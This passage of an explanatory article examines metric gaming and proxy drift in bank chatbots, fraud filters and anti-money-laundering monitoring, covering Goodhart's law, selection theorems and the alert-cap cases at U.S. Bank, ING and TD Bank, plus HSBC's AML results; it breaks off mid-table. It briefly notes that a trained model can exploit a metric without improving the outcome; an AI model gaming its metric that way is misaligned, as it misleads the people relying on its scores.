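# Metric gaming and proxy drift in the evaluation of AI systems in financial services

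## What the metrics measure and how they come apart from outcomes

Banks use automated systems, many of them built with machine learning, to answer customers' questions, stop fraudulent card payments and look for money laundering. Managers and supervisors judge these systems by metrics such as satisfaction scores, alert counts and false-positive rates. Banks and their supervisors ultimately care about whether a system solved a customer's problem, made a sound decision or detected a crime. These outcomes are often slow, expensive or impossible to observe, so banks measure a proxy, a quantity that is easier to collect and usually moves with the outcome.

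A proxy often shares the outcome's name, which makes the gap between them easy to overlook. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a medical example. Researchers looked for the entries in patients' records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among them. The data recorded billing codes for strokes, not the strokes themselves, and people get billing codes by seeing doctors, so the model had largely identified heavy users of healthcare. Similarly, when a bank marks a case "suspicious", the label records an investigator's judgement, and nobody may ever learn whether a crime was committed.

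### What the systems do

A customer-service bot answers written or spoken questions in place of a member of staff. Kiplinger's *AI ChatBots Create Risks, Frustration for Bank Customers, Report Says* reports that an estimated 37% of the US population interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022, for tasks such as paying bills, checking balances and reviewing transactions. Most bots then chose from preset replies, while newer ones write their answers with a language model. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, customers expect timely, straightforward answers regardless of the technology used. Banks rarely observe directly whether customers get this outcome, so they rely on two proxies. The satisfaction score is the average customer rating after an interaction, or the percentage of ratings that are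 favourable. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff.

satisfaction score = favourable ratings ÷ all ratings given

containment rate = contacts that end without staff ÷ all contacts

Suppose 10,000 people message a bank's chatbot. 7,000 of them never reach a person, and 1,000 of the 10,000 leave a rating, 800 of them good. The bank can report 70% containment and 80% satisfaction. The containment rate counts customers who gave up along with those whose problem the chatbot solved, and the satisfaction score leaves out the 9,000 who left no rating.

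A fraud filter gives each card payment a risk score, and the bank blocks or examines those above a threshold. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a design in which investigators check the flagged payments and their verdicts are used for further training. Fraud is rare, with a rate of 0.173% in one card dataset in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). But cardholders tend to notice payments they did not make, and card issuers set a deadline for disputing them, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes. Banks therefore learn about much of the fraud, but only after a delay.

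Transaction monitoring, the software that scans customers' payments for signs of money laundering, has no such complaint to wait for. In *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, Jensen and Iosifidis (2022) describe how the system raises an alert, which a bank officer reviews and either dismisses or reports to the authorities in a suspicious activity report (SAR), called a suspicious transaction report in some countries. In their joint examination manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, US bank supervisors describe a longer process that runs from the alert through the decision and the filing to continued monitoring, and they warn that a breakdown at any step can harm the reporting. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) was testing a further layer, in which a model scores the alerts raised by 70 to 100 rules.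 The bank automatically closes the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team evaluates those closures.

Jensen and Iosifidis point out that money laundering has no direct victim, and banks generally get little feedback on the reports they file. A bank therefore knows how many alerts it raised and how many it reported, but not how many of its customers are laundering money.

### A bank with a million customers

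A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. (A real bank could not know how many customers launder money, but the calculation requires a number.) The hypothetical bank's monitoring system flags 95% of the launderers and 5% of the innocent customers.

| Metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | true alerts + false alerts | 950 + 49,950 = 50,900 |
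| Recall | true alerts ÷ all launderers | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | false alerts ÷ all innocent customers | 49,950 ÷ 999,000 = 5% |
| Precision | true alerts ÷ all alerts | 950 ÷ 50,900 = 1.9% |
| False discovery rate | false alerts ÷ all alerts (1 − precision) | 49,950 ÷ 50,900 = 98.1% |

The false-positive rate divides the 49,950 false alerts by the number of innocent customers, while the false discovery rate divides them by the total number of alerts. Bankers and researchers often call the false discovery rate the "false-positive rate". Kaminski and Schonert's *The neglected art of risk detection* (2017) works through nearly the same case and calculates a "false-positive rate" of over 98%, which is the false discovery rate. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) likewise reports "false positives rates around 95–98%" for rule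 systems. Taken literally, a false-positive rate of 95% would mean that the bank in the example had flagged 949,050 innocent people, but the term usually means that 19 in 20 alerts are false. At a recall of 95%, the bank would have that share of false alerts with a false-positive rate of only 1.8%.

So "95% false positives" is compatible with an accurate system. There are 999 innocent customers for every launderer, and a small error rate on a very large group yields more alerts than a high success rate on a tiny one. The alerts still carry information. About one flagged customer in 54 is a launderer, against one in 1,000 among all customers. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of customers who are truly bad:

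precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence strongly affects the result of that formula. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a model tested on synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. The model caught 60% of the suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of the benign ones, so half its alerts were true. The paper compares this with rule-based monitoring, where fewer than one alert in twenty is true, but cautions that the model's precision would be lower at the rates found in production. In the million-customer bank, the same model would raise 600 true alerts and 149,850 false ones, or about one true alert in 250.

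Overall accuracy, the share of customers whom the system sorts correctly, is an even poorer guide. The system in the example scores 95%, but one that never raised an alert would score 99.9%. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) similarly warns that where about one case in a thousand is laundering, a model with a high ROC-AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks guilty cases above innocent ones, can still overwhelm investigators with false alerts.

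A low false discovery rate does not prove good detection either. Kaminski and Schonert give the example of a control that catches only half of the true cases but wrongly flags just 0.01% of the rest, for a false discovery rate of 17%. In the million-customer bank, it would raise about 600 alerts, 500 of them true. Investigators would much prefer it to the original system, but it would miss 500 launderers instead of 50. Kaminski and Schonert argue mainly for fewer false alerts, but they add that controls must detect a large percentage of the true cases.

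A bank's routine counts leave out the launderers it misses, because it learns the truth only about cases it chose to flag. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. In the example, the 50 missed launderers are among 949,100 unflagged customers, or roughly one in 19,000. A thorough investigation of 1,000 unflagged customers, picked at random, would have about a 5% chance of finding even one. In below-threshold testing, investigators try to look where misses are more likely by examining a sample of cases that fell just short of an alert.

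### Goodhart's law

None of the figures discussed so far changed because someone was trying to change them. Economists saw the effect of such deliberate pressure in monetary policy and named it Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Around 1970, Goodhart and colleagues estimated how much money the British public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relationship no longer held for £M3, the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred.

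In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of this to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest rates. Some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. Critics blamed lax policy instead. The relation for M1, a narrower measure of money, stayed stable throughout. When such relations failed in other countries, the one for the central bank's chosen indicator also almost always failed worst.

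Goodhart turned the observation into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. The footnote claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart concedes in an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the evidence for his claim was thin, and the years in question also saw an oil shock and a property bust. The entry adds that authorities often want to show they met a target they set and may overlook manipulation to claim success, which matters for any supervised industry.

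### Four mechanisms

Goodhart stated his law without giving a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, because choosing the highest proxy score also favors scores that the noise has raised. It requires no misconduct and no change in the world. Suppose a vendor tests twenty equally good versions of a service bot, and the measured satisfaction scores are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the twenty will score, on average, 3.7 points above the true value. A vendor who shows only that trial is claiming an advantage that will disappear in use. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026)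 models the same best-of-many selection in scientific benchmarks and observes that AI reduces the resources needed for each further attempt, which can raise the number of attempts. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it is also the easiest of the four to correct for. A buyer who knows the size of the noise can discount the winning score.

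In the extremal variant, pressure moves the proxy into a range where its old relation to the outcome no longer holds. Containment, the share of contacts that stay with the bot, may be an example. While a bot handles balance enquiries and forgotten passwords, a contact that stays with it has usually been solved. A bank that pushes containment from 50% to 90% has to keep disputed charges and bereavement cases with the bot as well, and those customers may be stuck there even if the bot is no worse than before. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023) quotes the CFPB's term for this, a "doom loop" of repetitive, unhelpful replies with no way to reach a human. *Embedded Agency* rates this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply and often without warning.

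Causal Goodhart occurs when a bank changes a proxy directly, which breaks its correlation with the outcome. For example, chats tend to be short when the bot solves the customer's problem. If a manager concludes that short chats are good and imposes a five-minute limit, chats get shorter but no more problems get solved, because the short chats were a result of solving problems, not a cause. Similarly, raising the threshold for monitoring alerts reduces the number of alerts without reducing money laundering.

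Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. US law requires banks to report every currency transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as smurfing. They wanted to hide their money before the rule existed, and the rule only changed how they did it. Employees, by contrast, may acquire their aim from the bank's own incentives. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a (possibly invented) story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term relationships and put its employees under intense pressure to increase it. As a result, Thomas and Uminsky recount, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and card accounts without customers' consent.

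### Hard selection and thick tails

How much damage selection can do depends on the size and shape of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the simplest possible model:

metric = goal + discrepancy, or M = G + ξ

They keep only the candidates whose metric is at least some threshold m and examine how the average goal among them, E[G | M ≥ m], changes as m rises. The result depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare extremely fast under a normal distribution but slowly under a power law, which has a thick tail.

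In an invented example, a bank compares 1,000 configurations of a service bot. Their true quality, measured as the percentage of problems solved, is spread evenly from 40 to 60, with an average of 50. For 995 of them, the satisfaction score equals the true quality. The other five, whose quality also averages 50, ask for a rating only after an easy task has gone well, which adds 40 points to their scores. If the bank selects by score, the top 100 have an average quality of 58.6, the top 20 average 57.4, and the top ten average 55. The top five are the ones with inflated scores, and their average quality is 50, no better than five picked at random. When the discrepancies between score and quality have a thick tail, this effect continues however high the bank sets the bar, because there are always larger discrepancies beyond it.

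El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the discrepancy between metric and goal is independent of the goal, the effect of stricter selection depends on the distributions of the goal and the discrepancy. If both are normal, the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates falls very slowly towards zero, while the average goal keeps rising. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, the average goal first rises, then drops sharply back to its level without selection. While it drops, the correlation among the top candidates is negative. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the same limit for a wider class of thick-tailed discrepancies, and show that if the discrepancy is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, an unbounded goal grows without limit. Intuitively, an extreme metric value requires either an extreme goal value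 or an extreme discrepancy. When the discrepancy has the thicker tail, it is nearly always the cause, so an extreme metric value carries almost no information about the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for cases where the discrepancy between metric and goal is thick-tailed. When the two have a correlation of 0.9, which most analysts would consider excellent, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%.

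"Harmful" in these results means worse than milder selection. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, even the strictest threshold cannot lower the average goal below its unselected level, because candidates with a higher goal are at least as likely to pass any threshold. Selection can do worse than chance only if the discrepancy depends on the goal, with the worst candidates also the most likely to have a huge one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the harm has no limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another, in which the goal falls to its minimum. Banks have some reason to worry about this dependence, because launderers work harder than honest customers to make their payments look ordinary.

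How far the theorems apply to bank metrics is an empirical question. A satisfaction score capped at 100 cannot strictly have a thick tail, but below the cap it can behave as if it had one, as in the invented case. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measuring the tails of real proxies.

### Gaming, drift and who does the optimising

Metric gaming means raising a proxy in ways that do not improve the outcome, whether or not anyone intends it. Proxy drift means that the relation between a proxy and its outcome weakens over time, which can happen even if nobody does anything to raise the proxy. If half the launderers in the million-customer bank closed their accounts and honest customers replaced them, the same system would raise 475 true alerts and 49,975 false ones. Precision would fall from 1.9% to 0.9%, even though the software, staff and rules had not changed.

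*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) distinguishes real drift, in which a payment with given features becomes more or less likely to be fraudulent, from virtual drift, in which the mix of payments changes but the link between features and fraud does not. Ordinary changes in spending can be enough to cause problems for a fraud filter. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) looks for such shifts in Belgian card transactions from just three months of 2015, because a filter trained on one period may not suit the next.

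Gaming and drift can be hard to tell apart from the numbers alone. Drift could have broken Goodhart's money relation, given the oil shock and the property bust. But the comparison with M1 pointed to the pressure of control, because M1 was exposed to the same shocks without being the preferred measure.

Anyone affected by a metric can influence it. Managers set the targets and thresholds, and the pressure at Wells Fargo came from management. Vendors choose which trials to show and how often crimes appear in their test data. An investigator ranked by cases closed per day can dismiss doubtful alerts hastily. The bank then records each dismissal as a false positive, and if it trains a model on past decisions, the model learns to dismiss similar alerts.

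A model can exploit a metric without any motive to do so, because training selects the settings with the best score, whether or not they improve the outcome. Customers can game a metric too. A loan applicant who pays down a credit card just before the lender checks has improved their credit score more than their finances. Criminals go furthest, because they test the system. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* describes how fraudsters occasionally retry old attempts to check whether the filter still catches them.

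## The alert count: U.S. Bank's limits on its monitoring software

A bank has more control over its alert count than any fraudster or vendor, because it chooses the settings that produce the alerts. Managers at U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, for years fixed much of the count in advance. The main account of the case is the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' suspicious activity reports. The bank's parent company also agreed to a longer statement of facts with the US Department of Justice, so the main events are not in dispute.

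### A fixed number of alerts

In April 2004 the bank began using Searchspace, a commercial monitoring package. One of its tools, the Security Blanket, scored each transaction every month on how unusual it was for that customer. From 2005 the bank added queries, rules that search the transaction data for particular signs of money laundering, and eventually had 22.

On the vendor's recommendation, U.S. Bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, rather than choosing a score that represented a certain level of risk and investigating everything at or above it. The monthly number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew.

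Under a fixed quota, the cut-off score changes without anyone adjusting it. Suppose a bank investigates the 500 highest-scoring accounts out of 1,000,000, or the top 0.05%. If the bank doubles in size and keeps the quota, it investigates only the top 0.025%, and some accounts that would have triggered an alert before the expansion no longer do. If money laundering doubles as well, the bank still reports 500 alerts, because the quota sets the count regardless of what customers do.

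In its project memoranda, the bank usually justified the cuts as a way to concentrate on queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would have been reasonable if the bank had followed up the queries, but it also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. For several queries on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire activity (some possibly duplicates), and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

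The bank set the limits according to how many staff it had. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with over $340 billion in assets, it had 32. As early as 2005, internal documents described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and as a risk. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that the year's suspicious activity reports would be up 47% from 2007 and law enforcement inquiries up 123%, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The anti-money-laundering officer asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

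A separate setting suppressed repeat alerts. If an account had triggered an alert in the past 90 days, the queries could not flag it again. Such rules can save investigators from reading the same case twice, but this one applied however suspicious the new activity was, and even if the earlier alert had not led to a report. FinCEN cites a 2013 review of just three queries, which concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts, more than the Security Blanket's quota of 6,000 for a whole year.

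### Testing below the threshold

From 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several queries, which could show what its alert limits were missing. Each month, staff investigated a small sample of cases that had fallen less than 10% short of an alert. The share of these cases that warrant a report indicates how much the bank is missing near the cut-off, and a large share means the cut-off is too high.

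By October 2009 staff had tested 47 such cases that year and filed reports on 17. (The officer's memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 24% to 50% if staff drew the cases at random. Even at the low end, about one in four of the cases the bank was ignoring warranted a report.

In November 2011 staff reviewed the past year's tests and found that, on average, 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a report. The averages for the four queries ranged from 30% to 80%. Researchers have estimated that 95–98% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. Banks define false alerts differently, but the cases U.S. Bank was discarding appear to have been at least ten times as likely to lead to a report as the alerts that many banks investigate.

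A simple calculation shows why the yield just below the cut-off matters. Let p be the chance that investigating one more case leads to a report, v the value of a report and c the cost of an investigation. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as

p × v > c

If p is 50%, a bank would be right to stop investigating only if a report were worth less than the cost of two investigations. The law makes that argument even harder to defend, because a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction is suspicious.

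A cap on alerts can raise a bank's yield, the share of investigated alerts that lead to a report, while leaving suspicious activity unreported. In a hypothetical example, 60% of a bank's 500 highest-ranked cases deserve a report, and so do 50% of the next 500. With a cap of 500 alerts, the bank files 300 reports and its yield is 60%. Without the cap, it files 550 reports but its yield drops to 55%, so a manager judged by the share of false alerts would prefer the cap.

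Members of the committee that set U.S. Bank's thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank lacked the staff to investigate more alerts. In April 2012 the bank ended the testing and kept the caps. The reason recorded in the minutes was that a "majority" of the customers found in the tests would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who proposed this explanation acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. It also did not account for how long the others would carry on in the meantime. In the statement of facts, the parent company accepted that the bank ended the tests mainly because they kept finding reportable activity that the bank had no resources to address. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, could ask to see them.

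An independent validation, in which someone with no stake in the system checks whether it works, might also have exposed the caps. The OCC recommended one in 2008. In 2010 it found that the person who had done the validation was also primarily responsible for Searchspace. After that, the manager of Searchspace wrote the validations, asked a colleague to sign them, and assured the colleague that he or she was not "validating anything". The manager expected the OCC to insist one day on outside auditors, who would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars.

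### The look-back

Around 2014, a consultant hired by the bank sampled 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits. For 26 of them (38%), the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. The OCC issued a consent order in October 2015, and the bank then reviewed old transactions to find what it should have reported.

| Gap in monitoring | Period reviewed | Late reports | Value |
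|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Alert caps (separate review of queries) | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |
| Transfers through a large money transmitter | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |

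Alert suppression thus accounts for 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. The true total must be higher, because the bank had kept the caps for at least five years and each review covered only six months.

The four reviews together generated 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts, far below the 50% rate in the earlier tests. The tests had sampled only the cases closest to the cut-off, while the look-back also covered other gaps, and a single report can cover several alerts. Applying the 50% rate to every suppressed alert would have greatly overestimated the number of missed reports. The reports also record only suspicions, and investigators working under a consent order may file more readily than usual. But the bank's own tests had also found suspicious activity among suppressed alerts years earlier, when its managers had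 strong reason to want a low figure.

The US Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives the parent company's penalty as $528 million, including $75 million for the OCC. FinCEN's settlement added $70 million. By the time of the 2018 settlement, the bank had replaced Searchspace, spent more than $200 million on improvements and employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

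### Three alerts a day at ING

ING, a Dutch bank, ran a stricter version of the same scheme from 2010 to 2016 and called it "topping". According to *Investigation Houston* (2020), an English copy of the Dutch prosecutors' statement of facts, the software stopped monitoring certain categories of money-laundering signals for the day once it had produced a set number of alerts. For several categories the limit was three alerts a day, or at most 1,095 a year. The bank based the limits largely on how many alerts its staff could handle. One internal recommendation was to "top off the (over)abundance of alerts" to reduce the workload, and someone had commented that the bank was already doing so.

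With only three places a day, the order of the queue mattered, and ING sorted accounts by percentage change. In the prosecutors' example, an account that normally sees transactions of €100 has one of €10,000, which is 100 times the usual size. The system ranked it above an account that went from €1 million to €99 million, which is 99 times. ING also monitored each account separately, so a customer could spread small transactions across several accounts without standing out in any of them.

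U.S. Bank tested below its limits and then stopped. ING never sampled the alerts it had cut off. It conceded in an internal memorandum that it had for years "only monitored the tip of the iceberg". Prosecutors concluded that ING had missed a significant number of signals, but without samples they could not estimate how many.

Even the alerts that ING did produce were a poor guide to what it detected. A trader in women's underwear laundered about €150 million through the bank, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention*. The software raised alerts on the flows, but staff dismissed them with almost no investigation. Couvée adds in *Dutch Prosecutors Assess Record Money-Laundering Penalty Against ING* that the bank first reported the customer in August 2013, three years after the first internal alert.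 An alert count would include those early alerts as if the monitoring had worked.

ING paid €775 million, including €100 million that prosecutors said it had saved on compliance staff. They did not prosecute any individuals.

### Unmonitored transactions at TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left 92% of its transactions out of its monitoring software from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). These transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. The bank did not monitor domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries payroll and bill payments between US accounts), most checks, or transfers between its own accounts.

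An alert count cannot reveal a gap like this, because transactions that never enter the system produce no alerts, true or false. Nor can below-threshold testing, since those transactions have no score to fall short with. Only a sample drawn from all transactions could do it. The exclusions also put a ceiling on recall:

overall recall = share of bad cases monitored × recall among monitored cases

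If suspicious money had been spread evenly across the bank's transactions by value, software that caught 95% of the suspicious money in the transactions it monitored would have caught 25% of the total. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the unmonitored transactions included both lower-risk and higher-risk types.

TD Bank looked busy because it had backlogs of alerts, but it did not monitor most of its payments. In 2019 a consultant found that outdated settings were generating a large volume of alerts, which kept staff from concentrating on high-risk customers. Almost all of the bank's changes to the software from 2014 to 2022 reduced the number of alerts. It added no new scenarios (its name for detection rules) and removed at least nine. For high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would not increase the number of false positives.

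One gap came from a threshold that customers could hardly reach. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These scenarios flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days. An absence of Zelle alerts would therefore have been little evidence that there was no suspicious activity. In July 2021 executives nevertheless told the OCC that the bank was carrying out "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

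TD Bank's managers knew about the U.S. Bank case. After the 2018 settlement, the officer in charge of TD Bank's US anti-money-laundering compliance told an oversight committee that staff tested below the threshold "for each one of our scenarios". From 2018 through 2022, the bank did threshold testing on one of about 40 scenarios. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and two of them benefited because the bank had switched off cash scenarios in 2011 and did not replace them until late 2022. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, and the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* puts the combined penalties at $1.8 billion.

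### Risk-based thresholds and staffing caps

Compliance managers have a serious argument for alert limits. Every bank has a limited number of investigators, so any threshold is in effect a cap. In any single month, investigating the 500 highest-scoring cases is the same as setting the threshold at the 500th case's score. Sending more alerts to the same staff may only lead them to dismiss cases more hastily. US supervisors accept part of this argument, and the FFIEC concedes in its examination manual that a bank cannot, as a practical matter, detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

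In its examination procedures, the FFIEC writes that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" allows a bank to consider its staffing, but the bank must also be able to explain why its thresholds suit its risks, and must test them periodically.

When risk rises, a risk-based threshold produces more alerts and the bank has to find people to investigate them, whereas a staffing cap keeps the number of alerts the same and leaves the extra cases uninvestigated. The settings alone may not show which method a bank is using. In 2012 a new anti-money-laundering officer at U.S. Bank ordered an end to the Security Blanket's fixed quota. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds that looked risk-based, but they had chosen the scores to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly count then ranged from 380 to 610, and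 the caps on queries stayed until 2014.

How a bank chose the number and how it responds to contrary evidence are therefore better guides than the form of the rule. If U.S. Bank's tests had led to reports in 2% of cases, it could have argued that its 32 investigators should spend their time on other work instead of more alerts. At 50%, a shortage of investigators was a reason to hire more. A bank that cannot hire quickly can still keep testing and tell its supervisor what it is finding. U.S. Bank ended the tests, and its compliance staff did not disclose the caps even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts.

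### Machine-learning scores with an adjustable cut-off

Searchspace dates from the early 2000s, before current AI, so the case is not evidence of how well a modern model detects money laundering. It is still relevant because a machine-learning model also gives each customer or transaction a score, and someone at the bank has to choose the cut-off. They can set it to match the number of investigators, as U.S. Bank's staff did in 2013.

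A bank's capacity to investigate can also affect how it tunes its model. Google's AML AI, a machine-learning product for transaction monitoring, requires the bank to specify how many customers it will investigate each month. According to Google Cloud's *Class PerformanceTarget (0.1.3)*, this number controls how the bank evaluates the model, and first-time users should enter the average number they investigate under their existing system. Specifying a number is sensible because the model that best ranks the top 500 customers may not best rank the top 5,000, and the bank can still investigate more customers than it specified. But if U.S. Bank had followed this advice in 2012, it would have tuned a new model to its existing caps.

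A better model makes a cap less harmful, because more of the 500 places go to customers who warrant investigation. It also makes below-threshold testing easier, because a single score ranks all customers, whereas U.S. Bank had to test query by query. But the bank still has to do the testing, and a model trained on a capped system's records is affected by selective labels. If the bank labels uninvestigated cases below the cap as innocent, the model learns to give similar cases low scores. In the samples that U.S. Bank took just below its thresholds, about half of such labels would have been wrong.

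Re-alert suppression and TD Bank's exclusions work the same way whatever produces the score. A more accurate model would still not have checked the 92% of transactions that TD Bank did not feed into its software.

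## The false-positive rate: HSBC's money-laundering detection system

U.S. Bank's managers held down their alert count by limiting what staff investigated. HSBC, a London-based bank, reports that with a machine-learning system it raises far fewer false alerts and finds more crime. Nothing published suggests that HSBC gamed these figures. But false alerts can fall for several reasons, some of which leave more criminals undetected, and outsiders have little information to determine which reasons apply.

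HSBC developed the system with Google Cloud and calls it Dynamic Risk Assessment. Google sells the core of it to other banks as AML AI. HSBC's older software flagged transactions that matched rules its staff had written. AML AI instead gives every customer a risk score each month, according to Google Cloud's *AML AI overview*. It calculates the score from the customer's transactions, connections to other accounts, and the identity and background information the bank holds. Scores run from 0 to 1, but Google Cloud's *AML AI glossary* warns against reading a score as the probability that the customer is laundering money.

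HSBC ran a trial of the system in 2019 and operational tests in early 2021, then introduced it for British personal customers in the second half of 2021, according to *HSBC*, a profile for the research firm Celent (Katkov, 2023). It added British business customers in early 2022, and Mexico and Singapore later that year. In the UK, the system re-examines two years of data every month, or about 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts. This takes a few days, whereas the old software took about a month.

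### The published results

HSBC claims in *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* that it finds "two to four times more financial crime" than before, with 60% fewer false-positive cases. It gives no comparison period there, but May (2023), one of its financial-crime executives, compares the 12 months after launch with the 12 months before in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*. May leaves out the first month after launch, when a backlog of old cases could have inflated the result. Identified crime doubled in commercial banking and almost quadrupled in retail banking.

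Sources apply the 60% figure to different quantities. May uses it for the fall in all alerts, true and false together, and Google Cloud (2023) also applied it to alert volumes when it launched the product. HSBC applies it to false positives, which it describes as unnecessary calls to customers about legitimate activity. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), published by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, also applies it to false positives but does not define them. Its case study concerns an unnamed "Bank A" whose details match HSBC's.

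These definitions can give quite different counts, because investigators can close many alerts without calling anyone. Google Cloud's announcement contains two more definitions, with figures for the industry's rule-based systems: over 95% of alerts prove false at the first review, and about 98% never lead to a SAR. In a bank with 50,900 alerts, about 1,500 would pass the first review but never lead to a SAR, and only the second definition counts these as false positives.

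Google Cloud measured the increase in "financial crime found" by the number of SARs that HSBC filed, not by proven crimes.

Katkov reports that SAR conversion, the share of alerts that lead to a SAR, also rose, but gives no number. The other claims imply one. If a bank raises 60% fewer alerts and files two to four times as many SARs, its conversion rate rises by a factor of between

2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 and 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10

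If the bank started at the industry figure of 2 SARs per 100 alerts, it would now raise 40 alerts and file 4 to 8 SARs. False alerts would fall from 98 to between 32 and 36, a drop of 63–67%, so the claims are reasonably consistent. However, 80–90% of the remaining alerts would still be false. HSBC has not published its own starting rate, and one SAR can cover several alerts, so the real numbers may differ.

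*How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue) reports that Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, told a conference in October 2025 that the bank was finding more than twice as many SARs as under its rules. According to HSBC's *Technology*, the bank filed nearly 137,000 SARs in 2025 and monitored about 980 million transactions a month. In June 2026 HSBC announced a wider partnership with Google Cloud that includes generative AI for financial crime, and said it expected to intervene twice as fast when it detects a risk (HSBC, 2026). None of these figures measures how much crime HSBC misses.

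### Three routes to the same reduction

The hypothetical bank with 1,000 launderers among its 1,000,000 customers started with 950 true alerts and 49,950 false ones. Cutting false alerts by 60% would leave 19,980. The bank could do that by improving the model, raising the threshold, or having investigators relabel borderline cases.

| | Original system | Better model | Higher threshold | Relabelling |
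|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 50,900 | 20,930 | 20,680 | 50,900 |
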